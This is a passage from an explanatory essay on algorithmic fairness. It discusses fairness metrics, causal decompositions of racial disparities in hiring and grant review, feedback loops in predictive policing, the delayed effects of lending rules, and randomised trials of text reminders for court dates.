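| Conditional demographic parity | No | Group differences in the chosen variable, such as salary |
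| Demographic parity | No | Nothing about outcomes |
| Counterfactual fairness | No | A causal model of how group membership affects the decision |

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to make opportunities more equal as well as to stop new discrimination. On that reading, a company that uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions may have to justify the inequalities its decisions preserve. Wachter and colleagues think the choice of metric matters less when people use the metric only to diagnose a system, as Mitchell and colleagues intend.

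The loan example suggests that the choice of metric also affects whether injustice is noticed. A bank that tracked only error rates would see the gaps between women and men vanish as its model approached perfection, even if employers still paid women less. To notice the problem, it would have to look at approval rates, or at base rates, which are not a fairness metric. So the metrics at issue in the COMPAS debate are poorly suited to revealing underlying injustice when prediction is very good. They reveal more when prediction is poor, because unequal base rates then tend to produce unequal errors.

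### Two assumptions about what the data mean

In 2016, the computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguished the traits an institution wants to base a decision on from the traits it can observe. For example, an employer wants to hire people who will be good at selling, but has only CVs and interviews to judge them by. The employer therefore has to assume something about how this evidence relates to selling ability, and Friedler and colleagues described two such assumptions.

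"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that differences between people's CVs roughly match differences in their ability. An employer who believes this will treat people with similar CVs alike. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups are, on average, about the same in the traits that matter. If one group's CVs look worse, an employer who believes this will blame the way CVs measure ability and may adjust the scores until the groups score equally, which leads to demographic parity. An employer cannot tell from the CVs alone which assumption is right.

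Hertweck and colleagues noticed that "we're all equal" can mean either that groups have equal abilities today or that they have equal potential at birth, which unequal lives may then turn into unequal abilities. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, in which women's credit histories show lower repayment than men's. Lenders might have allowed men more delays, so that equally reliable women have worse records, which would be statistical bias. Or women might more often be single parents, which makes loans harder to repay. In that case, the records are accurate and women do have more trouble repaying, even if they had the same potential as men. A lender could then believe both that what it sees is what it gets and that we're all equal in potential.

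### Demographic parity as a response to societal bias

Demographic parity corrects a mistake if lenders' leniency towards men explains the records, and the bank may lose nothing. If single parenthood explains them, parity requires the bank to lend to people less likely to repay, and that needs a moral defence.

Hertweck and colleagues base such a defence on responsibility. A woman has no control over a lender's leniency towards men, so it seems unfair to refuse her a loan because of it. She also has no control over many of the circumstances that affect her ability to repay, so perhaps the bank shouldn't hold those against her either. This argument doesn't cover every difference between groups. Some philosophers think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. To decide whether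 parity is called for, the bank needs a view about which inequalities are unjust.

Parity also has some support in law. According to Wachter and colleagues, it matches some of the tests European courts use for indirect discrimination, although those courts don't require exact equality and let an institution justify a disparity.

The case against parity is easiest to see with the perfect predictor. If the bank still makes 1,000 loans but must approve women and men at the same rate, it will approve 500 of each. It will then refuse 100 men who would have repaid and lend to 100 women who will default. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that parity applied blindly could bankrupt members of the disadvantaged group and worsen inequality. Parity also leaves the women's wages unchanged, so calling the metric "transforming" seems to overstate what it does.

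The objection has less force when the decision helps people whatever they do afterwards, as release from jail does. A loan helps only if the borrower can manage the payments, but as Mitchell and colleagues note, whether they can may depend strongly on the loan's terms. If lower interest or a longer repayment period would let most of those 100 women repay, the bank could offer those terms, approve both groups equally and harm far fewer people.

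Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule that an institution should require parity exactly when injustice or mismeasurement explains the differences between groups. They use two counterexamples to argue that knowing whether those differences are just isn't enough to decide whether to require parity.

### Three kinds of path from race to hiring

Researchers use causal methods to try to separate the sources of a disparity. Mitchell and colleagues draw a simple graph for hiring in which arrows stand for causes. In the graph, history affects a person's race and their family's socioeconomic status at birth. Race and family status each affect both education and the hiring decision, and education also affects hiring. No arrow connects race and family status, which are correlated only because history shaped both.

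- **Direct path**: race → hiring. A manager prefers a white applicant to a Black applicant with the same background and education.
- **Indirect path**: race → education → hiring. A school steers Black pupils into easier classes, and they leave with weaker qualifications.
- **Back-door paths**: race ← history → family status → hiring, with or without education as a further step. Slavery and segregation left many Black families poorer, and their children have fewer contacts and less schooling.

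Causal definitions of fairness can be stated using D(a), the decision if an applicant's race were set to a, and M(a), the education the applicant would then have had. Counterfactual parity requires the average decision to be the same whichever race is set, E[D(a)] = E[D(a′)]. A weaker definition requires only that race have no average direct effect on the decision, E[D(a)] = E[D(a′, M(a))], where D(a′, M(a)) is the decision if race were changed to a′ but education stayed as it would have been under a.

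Causal definitions ignore back-door paths. Changing an applicant's race in the graph does not change their family's status at birth, because no arrow leads from race to family status. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that the influences behind these "spurious" effects come before the protected attribute in the causal order. That is a good reason not to call the resulting differences effects of race, but it doesn't show that they are just. Mitchell and colleagues point out that health researchers count differences that arise through family status at birth as part of a health disparity.

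Fairness metrics that use only decisions, outcomes and groups cannot distinguish the paths. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, show that this is true even with unlimited data. They discuss the University of California, Berkeley, where a 1975 analysis found a 14 percent difference in admission rates in favour of men. Admissions staff might have preferred men, or women might have applied to different departments. Either could have produced the overall rates.

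### Taking a hiring gap apart

Here is an invented example. An employer hires 475 of 1,000 white applicants and 275 of 1,000 Black applicants, a gap of 20 points. Suppose a researcher has established these facts:

- 70 percent of the white applicants and 30 percent of the Black applicants come from better-off families.
- Coming from a better-off family raises the chance of having a degree by 40 points. Among people with the same family background, being Black lowers it by 10 points.
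- A degree raises the chance of being hired by 50 points and a better-off family raises it by 5. Being Black lowers it by 5, all else equal.

The researcher can then multiply the effects along each path.

| Path | Calculation | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 5 points |
| Indirect, through education | 10% × 50 | 5 points |
| Back-door, family status → hiring | 40% × 5 | 2 points |
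| Back-door, family status → education → hiring | 40% × 40% × 50 | 8 points |
| Total | | 20 points |

If the employer stopped discriminating, the gap would fall to 15 points. If schools also treated Black and white pupils from similar families alike, it would fall to 10. The hiring system would then satisfy counterfactual parity, even though it hired 47.5 percent of white applicants and 37.5 percent of Black applicants. The remaining gap, half the original, would come entirely from back-door paths.

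The contributions add up here because each effect is the same for everyone. Zhang and Bareinboim derived a more general decomposition in 2018. Effects can also work in opposite directions. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives an example with a direct effect of one-sixth against women and a spurious effect of one-sixth in their favour. Such effects can cancel, so an employer might discriminate against women and still hire both sexes at similar rates.

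### Using the decomposition to choose a target

In *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, a preprint of a 2018 journal article, Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) ask how much a disparity would shrink if somebody changed one of its causes. This question is separate from which causal paths are unfair and can have a different answer.

In the hiring example, equalising family background would remove both back-door contributions and leave a gap of 10 points. Equalising education across the races, whatever the reason for the difference, would do more. It would remove the indirect path and the larger back-door path, because both run through education. Jackson and VanderWeele's formula for the gap that remains is

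gap after equalising both + (share of the family effect that bypasses education) × (part of the gap due to family background).

A better-off family raises the chance of being hired by 25 percentage points. Education accounts for 20 of those points, so one-fifth of the effect does not come through education. The remaining gap is 5 + 1/5 × 10 = 7 points.

An analyst could easily get this wrong by equalising education only among people from similar families. That would halve the gap within those families, from 10 points to 5, but the overall gap would fall only from 20 to 15, because Black applicants would still come from poorer families and have less education as a result.

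Jackson and VanderWeele applied the method to a long-running American survey of men who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. By 2006, the white men earned $26.10 an hour on average and the Black men $17.40. Jackson and VanderWeele measured family background by the mother's schooling, household income and poverty, and used a test of reading and mathematics as a proxy for education.

| Intervention | Invented hiring gap | Gap in log wages (Black men's wages relative to white men's) |
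|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 0.41 (34% lower) |
| Equalise family background | 10 points | 0.30 (26% lower) |
| Equalise education | 7 points | 0.14 (13% lower) |
| Equalise both | 5 points | 0.11 (10% lower) |

Equalising test scores alone would remove about two-thirds of the gap in log wages, nearly as much as equalising test scores and family background together. Equalising years of schooling would remove only 27 percent. For incarceration, equalising test scores would reduce the gap by 65 percent, and equalising years of schooling would reduce it by 13 percent. This suggests that a government should focus more on what children learn than on how long they stay in school. Jackson and VanderWeele mention funding schools from a source other than local property taxes as one possibility.

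The wage estimate for test scores is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.10, so the remaining gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.34. The method also assumes that the researchers measured everything that affects both test scores and wages, but they had no data on the parents' occupations, for example. Trials would also be needed to find out whether any programme can equalise test scores.

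A causal decomposition can add to a fairness metric, within limits, by estimating how much a gap would shrink if the groups were alike in particular ways. In *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026) examined how the US National Institutes of Health chooses which grant applications a panel will discuss. Between 2014 and 2016, about 56 percent of white applicants' proposals and 44 percent of Black applicants' proposals in their data reached discussion. Equalising career stage, type of degree and the funding level of the applicant's institution would barely have reduced the gap, while equalising reviewers' preliminary scores would have cut it to 0.1 percentage points.

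The preliminary scores largely determine which proposals a panel discusses, so this result mostly shifts the question to why the scores differ. It is still useful for ruling out possible fixes. In January 2025, the agency replaced reviewers' separate ratings of the investigators and their research environment with a single judgement of whether there were gaps in either, partly to reduce the influence of reputation. When Prakash and colleagues simulated a similar change on the old data, using cut-offs based on past discussion rates, the racial gap hardly changed. This is close to the kind of formal analysis Mitchell and colleagues hoped for, one that suggests changing the decision procedure won't be enough. But the analysis also needed a causal model and a list of alternatives, not just a measure of the gap.

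### "Had this applicant been white"

The direct and indirect effects in the hiring example depend on what would have happened if a Black applicant had been white, a condition that some statisticians consider too vague to use. It could mean changing his appearance on the day of the interview, his parents, or several centuries of his ancestors' history. Each change would produce a different person with a different chance of getting the job. Mitchell and colleagues contrast the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who allows such counterfactuals without saying how they would come about, with the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, who allow them only for a well-defined intervention.

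One reply is to find such an intervention, such as sending employers résumés that are identical except for whether the name is typical among Black people. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes similar experiments in which clinicians assess fictitious patients of different races. It adds that some scholars still find the meaning of discrimination ambiguous in these cases, while others reject the demand for an intervention.

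The résumé experiment makes the question precise by narrowing it to the effect of the name. In the hiring example, swapping the names would reveal the 5 points of direct discrimination but not the other 15, because the applicants' schooling and family background would stay the same.

Jackson and VanderWeele avoid the problem by never changing anyone's race. They ask how the gap would change if education or family background were different, which requires no view about whether race is a cause. The employer may or may not be responsible for the 5 points left after both changes.

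Their approach still requires a judgement about which differences count as part of the disparity. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) proposes that analysts make this judgement openly by listing the "allowable" characteristics they will adjust for. Health agencies usually adjust for age and sex. If an analyst also treated family background as allowable, the initial hiring gap would be 10 points instead of 20, with the same data.

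## What changes when decisions affect later behaviour and data?

A bank that refuses someone a loan this year affects that person's finances next year. The usual fairness metrics leave out such effects because they are calculated on a single batch of decisions, as if the effects ended with the recorded outcome. Chouldechova and Roth point out that if a university lowers its entry requirements for one group, that group's qualifications may rise over time, because more of its children will have parents who went to university and more pupils will think it worth preparing to apply. A metric calculated in the first year would reflect the lower requirements but not the later rise in qualifications.

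### Can profiling increase crime?

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the problem with Harcourt's argument in *Against Prediction*, a book on profiling and risk assessment, that prediction tools may increase total crime. Police with a fixed number of officers can search one group more only by searching everyone else less. The first group may then offend less, but the others may offend more.

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people belong to a minority group and 4,000 to the majority. The police make 500 searches a year and at first search 10 percent of each group. Because the minority offends at twice the majority's rate, the police then shift 100 searches from the majority to the minority.

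| | Equal search rates | Profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, minority | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Searches, majority | 400 (10%) | 300 (7.5%) |
| Offenders, minority | 120 (12%) | 110 (11%) |
| Offenders, majority | 240 (6%) | 280 (7%) |
| All offenders | 360 | 390 |
| Searches that find an offender | 36 | 43 |

The town now has 30 more offenders, but the police would probably call the change a success because they catch 43 offenders instead of 36. The town has also improved by the fairness metric that compares hit rates, because the groups' rates have moved closer together, from 12 and 6 percent to 11 and 7 percent.

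Crime rises because the extra searches deter only 10 people in the minority, while 40 people in the majority start offending. It would not rise if the minority's response were only slightly weaker than the majority's. Suppose both groups start with the same search rate and one offends twice as often. A small shift of searches towards that group increases crime only if its offending is less than half as responsive to searches as the other group's, in percentage terms.

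Nobody seems to know whether real groups differ this much. In a review of the book, Cosma Shalizi suggests they might, because people with few legal ways to earn a living may be less able to respond. The blog post *Minority Report Leon Neyfakh on Risk* (2011) calls a weaker response from high-offending groups a reasonable guess, but concedes that there is no evidence on how the groups compare. The data on police searches don't measure this difference either, as *Against Prediction* acknowledges. Another reviewer, Peter Moskos, found the argument intriguing, but "more as theory than as practice".

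There is better evidence that people adapt to screening in general. Harcourt (2006), in *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, cites studies which found that after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply but bombings, assassinations and hostage-takings rose by proportionally more. Terrorists are a special case, though, so these studies are weak evidence about whether ordinary drivers start carrying drugs when the police stop searching them.

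The argument also applies only to police who choose whom to search by offending rates. A force that knew how each group responds to searches could focus on the group in which a search deters the most crime, which in the invented town is the majority. To do that, it would need to estimate how searches affect offending, and a prediction of who will offend cannot provide that estimate.

### When a loan leaves a group worse off

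Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness criteria improve the later position of the groups they are supposed to protect. In their model, a bank lends to some applicants, and each borrower's credit score then rises after repayment or falls after default. Refused applicants keep their old scores. In the simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, so a borrower whose probability of repaying is ρ can expect a change of

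75ρ − 150(1 − ρ).

A borrower with a 60 percent chance of repaying loses an average of 15 points (45 − 60). A borrower with a two-thirds chance of repaying breaks even on average.

The bank's break-even point is higher, at an 80 percent chance of repayment if a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns. So it refuses applicants with a 67 to 80 percent chance of repaying, who would on average gain from a loan. A fairness criterion that makes the bank lend to these people helps their group, but one that also makes it lend to people much less likely to repay can do harm.

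Here is an invented disadvantaged group of 1,000 applicants, with the same gains and losses.

| Approval rate | Who gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 people with a 90% chance of repaying | +5.25 |
| 30% | also 200 people with a 75% chance | +9.0 |
| 60% | also 300 people with a 60% chance | +4.5 |
| 70% | also 100 people with a 40% chance | −1.5 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to 10 percent of the group. If demographic parity raises that rate to 30 percent, the group gains. At 60 percent, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the constraint, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 70 percent, the average score falls, which they call active harm.

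The size of the disadvantaged group affects the shared approval rate. Under demographic parity, a bank weighs bad loans in one group against lost profit in the other. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank stays close to the rate it prefers for the larger one, so parity is most likely to overshoot for small minorities.

Equal opportunity, which equalises true positive rates, can overshoot in the same way, but it can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If most of that group's future repayers are obviously good risks, an unconstrained bank may already approve a larger share of them than of the other group's repayers. Equalising the rates would then mean turning some of them down. Liu and colleagues found settings in which equal opportunity helps and parity harms, and others where the reverse is true.

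They tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as lending without a fairness constraint did. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered the group's average score. At that ratio, a bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above about 91 percent. It therefore refuses many more people who would benefit from a loan, and a fairness constraint can help more of them.

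The scores and default rates were real, but the 75 and 150 points were assumptions. The model also measures welfare only by credit score, which leaves out what borrowers did with the money. It does show that a group can end up worse off even if approval rates are equal when decisions are made, so anyone who wants to help that group has to find out how the loans affect it.

If bad data lead the bank to underestimate how well a group will repay, it lends the group too little, and a fairness constraint is then more likely to help.

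Liu and colleagues propose a more direct approach, in which the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit it loses. If that limit is high enough, the bank in their invented example would lend to 30 percent of the group. The bank would need a good estimate of how loans change scores, but wouldn't have to compare groups.

Later researchers have built such estimates into the training of models. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of choosing a model with an unfair delayed impact below a level the user sets. Such methods learn from the outcomes of earlier decisions, according to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), so the institution must first track what happened to the people it decided about.

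In the invented group, 700 of the 1,000 applicants have less than a two-thirds chance of repaying. If those estimates are the best available, no approval rule can make the loan good for these applicants on average. Approval rates and error rates alone would not show this.

### Can a temporary rule have a lasting effect?

Liu and colleagues hold each person's chance of repaying fixed, but in a labour market people may also change how much they invest in their skills, depending on whether they expect to be hired. Economists have long described how this can keep a group at a disadvantage. Employers expect less of its members and hold them to a higher standard, so fewer find training worthwhile, which confirms the employers' expectation.

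*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models a market with two groups of equal natural ability. Each group's reputation depends on how many of its members have recently done well at skilled work. Education costs more for members of the group with the worse reputation because that group has fewer resources.

Suppose that each group has 1,000 members and employers set one standard of education for everyone. In the advantaged group 300 members meet it, and in the disadvantaged group 100 do. Employers treat equally educated people alike, so hiring satisfies individual fairness. But because fewer of its members hold skilled jobs, the disadvantaged group keeps its poor reputation, and its next generation faces the same obstacles.

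Hu and Chen's remedy applies only to entry-level jobs, where employers must hire from each group in proportion to its size. In the example, they would hire the best 200 from each group. For later jobs, employers can hire purely on past performance. As more members of the disadvantaged group do well, its reputation improves and education becomes easier for its next generation. Hu and Chen prove that the market in their model eventually settles at equal outcomes, after which the rule has no effect because employers would hire in those proportions anyway.

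They also prove that if demand for skilled workers stays high, neither group is worse off in this final state than it would be in the long run under unconstrained hiring. But in the first year of the example, 100 advantaged applicants would lose a place.

This result complicates the distinction between changing decisions and changing the world, because in Hu and Chen's model a different hiring rule eventually makes qualifications equal. Someone who looked at a single year would see unequal education and correctly conclude that no hiring rule could be both even-handed about qualifications and equal in its results that year. But they could be too quick to infer that the remedy must lie outside the decision system.

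This result depends on the model's assumptions. For example, the mechanism would stop working if a better group reputation did not make education cheaper. Chouldechova and Roth say that most such models are similarly sensitive to their assumptions, and that they establish that long-term effects matter without giving robust guidance on what to do about them. The contrast with lending supports their point, since demographic parity can lower a group's credit scores in one model and bring lasting equality in another, largely because the two models assume different responses to being chosen.

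### How patrols create their own evidence

A decision can also distort later data even when nobody's behaviour changes. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur to help commanders decide where to send patrols. If officers record the crimes they come across and the software learns from those records, areas with more patrols will appear to have more crime.

Kristian Lum, who co-wrote the review, and William Isaac tested this in 2016 with PredPol, a system that several American cities used. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes their simulation of police in Oakland, California, using the software to find drug crime. Lum and Isaac gave the software the city's past police records, and they used public health data to estimate actual drug use. When the simulated police recorded new crimes where they patrolled, the forecasts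 drifted away from the estimated drug use and kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. These were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

Ensign and colleagues explained the drift with an urn of red and black balls. The mix of balls represents the system's estimate of where crime occurs in a town with two areas, one red and one black, and one officer. Each day the officer draws a ball, returns it to the urn and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

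If the areas have equal crime rates, the officer never learns this. The long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If it started with one of each, every long-run split from all black to all red is equally likely.

If crime rates differ even slightly, the system eventually sends the officer only to the area with more crime. Suppose the chance of discovering a crime on a visit is 10 percent in the red area and 11 percent in the black area. When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, 110 black balls are added for every 100 red. Once the urn is 60 percent black, the officer also visits the black area more often, so 62 percent of the new balls are black. The black share of new balls is always higher than the black share of the urn, so the urn's share climbs towards 100 percent. Allocating visits in proportion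 to crime would send the officer to the black area 52 percent of the time.

Ensign and colleagues then ran a simulation using Lum and Isaac's estimates for Oakland. Based on estimated drug use, the area with the most past incidents should have received 57 percent of patrols when paired with the area with the second most, and 61 percent when paired with a randomly chosen area. In the simulation, it ended up with all the patrols in both cases.

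Crimes that residents report partly limit the feedback, because they enter the data regardless of where officers are. When reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the simulated shares settled much closer to the right ones, at about 60 and 66 percent by Ensign and colleagues' formula. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which is unlikely for drug use. In simulations of PredPol itself, forecasts remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

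Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers record. Suppose two areas both have a 10 percent crime rate, and the police spend 900 days in one and 100 in the other. They will record 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. If the department keeps each record with a probability equal to the share of days spent in the *other* area, it keeps about 9 from each, which matches their equal crime rates. With this correction, the urn simulations settled at the right shares and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them.

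So in this model, a statistical correction to the data the software receives is enough to stop the runaway feedback. The correction may fail if officers notice a larger share of the crimes in one area than in another, since the remaining records would still be skewed. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols reduce crime, as Harcourt's argument supposes, officers should gradually discover fewer crimes in an area that receives more patrols, which might slow the feedback.

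It is also uncertain how often this happens in practice. Chouldechova and Roth note that the software is generally proprietary, so outsiders don't know whether any system in use learns from arrests.

### What can a metric show over time?

In the two-area town, a department that checked its patrols once would find that 10 percent of visits to the red area and 11 percent of visits to the black area led to a discovered crime, which would not look alarming. If it recorded the black area's share of patrols every month and saw it rise from 50 to 60 to 75 percent while emergency calls from both areas stayed level, it would have good reason to suspect a feedback loop.

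A system can also meet a fairness metric each time it is measured but fail it over a longer period. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated lending, college admissions and the allocation of inspectors over many rounds. In the lending simulation, a bank that equalised true positive rates at every step did not equalise them over the whole period.

| | Group A | Group B |
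|---|---|---|
| Year 1: approved, of those who would repay | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Year 2: approved, of those who would repay | 90 of 100 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Both years | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

The bank treated the groups alike each year, but most of group A's good applicants came in the year it was strict. Whether that is unfair depends on why the bank was strict and why the groups applied at different times.

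A trend, like a single gap, can have several causes. Suppose the gap between two groups' approval rates falls from 20 points to 10 over five years. Earlier loans may have helped people in the disadvantaged group build up good credit. Weaker applicants from that group may have stopped applying after repeated refusals, which would narrow the gap without helping anybody. Or a recession may have hurt the other group more. The survey of long-term fairness mentions economic trends and changes in who applies as reasons a lender can't check its model once and assume it will stay fair.

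To choose between these explanations, the bank has to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. It could follow refused applicants as well as borrowers, or introduce a new rule in some branches before others and compare the results. A police department could send some patrols to randomly chosen areas. Without such a comparison, a gap that persists for years is a reason to doubt the current policy, but the institution can't tell whether another decision rule would have closed it.

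### When one person's decision affects another's outcome

Most fairness metrics also ignore what statisticians call interference, where a decision about one person affects someone else's outcome. Suppose two sisters apply for loans from a bank that earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If both get loans, they can help each other, and each has an 85 percent chance of repaying. If only one does, she has to support the other, and her chance falls to 70 percent. The bank expects to gain 0.5 units by lending to both and to lose 0.5 by lending to one. It should approve both or neither, but a cut-off applied to each sister separately cannot express that rule.

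Group reputation in Hu and Chen's model creates interference on a larger scale, because each worker's success lowers the cost of education for others in the group. An evaluation that counted only the benefit to the person hired would undervalue the hiring rule.

A related problem arises when several institutions make decisions about the same people. Chouldechova and Roth report that systems that are fair separately often satisfy no fairness criterion in combination. For example, two lenders could each satisfy demographic parity by approving half of the men and half of the women who apply to both. If they choose men independently but always approve the same women, 75 percent of the men can get a loan from at least one lender, compared with 50 percent of the women.

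## What can be done besides predicting, and does it work?

The remedies discussed so far mostly change a model, its data or its cut-off. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest changes that don't involve the model. A state could arrest fewer people, for instance by decriminalising marijuana, or change judges' options, as New Jersey did when it almost abolished money bail. Courts could also help defendants attend hearings, for example by sending text reminders. Researchers have tested some of these ideas, and the results matter because knowing that better prediction is not enough is of little use if nothing else works.

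### Looking for causes

A judge can learn from a risk score how likely a defendant is to miss court, but not what would get the defendant there. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argue that courts should use data mainly to find out what would help.

They point out that risk assessment in American criminal justice began in the 1920s with clinicians interviewing offenders to choose a treatment for them. In the 1970s, officials turned to regression models based on age and criminal record. These factors predict rearrest fairly well, but no programme can change them. Later tools added "criminogenic needs", such as unemployment or drug use, so that probation officers would have something to treat. But developers still used regression to choose these needs, so they picked needs that predicted rearrest, whether or not those needs caused it.

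Barabas and colleagues use an example from Prins and Reich to show how an intervention can fail. If heavy policing of a neighbourhood increases both rearrests and resentment of the police, resentment will predict rearrest. A probation officer may improve people's attitudes by sending them on a course, but the police would still arrest them just as often because the patrols haven't changed.

A regression can also miss an important cause. If no bus goes to a county's courthouse, that may be the main reason people there miss court, but it is equally true of everyone in the data, so a regression can't use it to tell one defendant from another. Barabas and colleagues make this point about poverty and other social conditions. If nearly everyone who gets arrested lives with these conditions, they won't predict which of those people will be arrested again, even if they cause much of the crime.

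They propose running experiments or, when an experiment would be impossible or unethical, comparing similar people who received different treatment. Machine learning would still be useful for suggesting what to test. They cite a survey that found researchers had used randomised experiments to evaluate only 16 percent of criminal justice interventions.

This seems to me a strong argument against treating a list of risk factors as a list of treatments, but a weaker one against prediction. If a drug programme has 50 places and 500 people want one, a trial showing that the programme works on average doesn't show who should get in, so someone still has to estimate who would benefit.

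The dispute over COMPAS's error rates helped prompt this proposal, though not by showing that a particular intervention was needed. Barabas and colleagues thought the argument about accuracy and parity had reached a dead end because nobody was asking what the tools were for.

### Two ways around the impossibility results

Green starts from the impossibility results and proposes two responses. The **relational response** is to reduce the inequalities that exist before a decision, and the **structural response** is to reduce how much depends on the decision. He takes both from work on equality by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin.

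In college admissions, for example, a university can judge all applicants by the same grades, which favours pupils from better schools, or it can make allowances for some applicants, which leads to lawsuits. The relational response would be to improve the worse schools. The structural response would be to create more ways to get a good job without a degree, so that rejection matters less.

The relational response avoids the impossibility theorem only if it makes base rates exactly equal, which is one of the theorem's exceptions. An imperfect model could then satisfy both separation and sufficiency. The structural response leaves base rates unchanged, so the theorem still applies and error rates may still be unequal, but errors do less harm.

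Green's relational measures for pretrial justice include repealing laws that criminalised minor conduct in order to control minorities, and improving access to education, welfare and housing, each of which has reduced crime in studies he cites. His structural measures include detaining fewer people, offering high-risk defendants support, and limiting the damage detention does to their jobs and their defence. He also cites research finding that detention prevents some crime in the short term but increases it later, with no net effect. If that is right, releasing more people would reduce safety less than a model of short-term risk would suggest.

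Green thinks ordinary fairness methods are appropriate when a disparity doesn't reflect a social hierarchy and the decision doesn't make one worse.

A partial relational response can be worthwhile even though the theorem still applies. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B miss court. A tool predicts missed appearances with a PPV and a TPR of 60 percent in both groups. The court then starts sending reminders, which cut missed appearances by a quarter in each group.

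| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss court, before reminders | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Miss court, after reminders | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| False positive rate, before | 27% | 10% | 17 points |
| False positive rate, after, if the court refits the tool and PPV and TPR stay at 60% | 17% | 7% | 10 points |
| False positive rate, after, if the tool flags the same people as before | 31% | 13% | 18 points |

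With a refitted tool, the gap shrinks from about 17 points to 10. A gap remains because group A still misses court twice as often as group B. But the tool now wrongly flags 180 people instead of 240, and 150 more people come to court.

The last row assumes that reminders work equally well for people the tool flags and people it doesn't. If the court doesn't update the tool, a quarter of the people it had correctly flagged now turn up and count as false positives. The PPV falls to 45 percent in both groups, and the gap in false positive rates widens slightly. A court that judged its reminders by that gap would think they had made things worse. This is a serious problem for anyone using a fairness metric to track reform, because the metric also depends on how recently the model was last updated.

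### Do court reminders work?

The reduction of a quarter is invented but plausible. For *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) worked with New York City on summonses for minor offences such as drinking in public. About 40 percent of people who received one missed their court date, and the court then issued a warrant for their arrest. Fishbane and colleagues suspected that many had forgotten the date or never noticed it, rather than chosen not to come, which is the usual explanation. The date was near the bottom of the form, below details such as the person's height and hair colour.

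They first redesigned the form, putting the date and place at the top and a bold warning about warrants on the front. Police officers switched to it at different times in 2016, as they finished their old pads or received new ones. This allowed a comparison between the last people to get the old form from a given officer and the first to get the new one. The new form reduced missed appearances by 6.2 percentage points, from 47 percent.

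The second study was a randomised trial among people who had given the police a phone number, about 11 percent of those who received the new form. Some got no messages, and the others got texts seven days, three days and one day before the hearing. Without texts, 37.9 percent missed court. Texts reduced this by 8 percentage points on average, or about a fifth. Messages that mentioned the risk of arrest worked better than those that only helped people plan their day, and a mixture of the two worked best, reducing missed hearings by 9.9 points. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the form and the texts together prevented at least 30,000 warrants in about three years.

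In a later trial that covered more serious charges, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to receive text reminders or none (*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, 2023).

| | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for missing the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Warrant for missing any court date during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% |
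| Jailed for missing court | 6.2% | 4.8% |

The effect on jail is the least certain of the three, since the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. But the texts cost only about 60 cents per client per case. If 1,000 clients have one case each, the county spends $600 and about 14 fewer of them go to jail, or roughly $43 for each person kept out.

Other trials have had weaker results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list four besides New York's:

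- Emanuel and Ho, with 30,870 people, found a reduction of 8.2 points from 21 percent, but no significant effect on jail bookings.
- Lowenkamp and colleagues, with 10,228 people, found a reduction of 2 points from 13 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance.
- Owens and Sloan, with 1,096 people who had housing, found a reduction of 6 points from 50 percent, also just short of significance.
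- Chivers and Barnes, with 946 people, found that warrants were 1.8 points *more* common among those who got texts, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Together, the trials make it likely that reminders help, but the size of the effect varies a lot from place to place. We would expect this variation if reminders work only for people who would otherwise forget or get confused. Someone who can't leave a child or miss a shift will still be absent from court even with a reminder.

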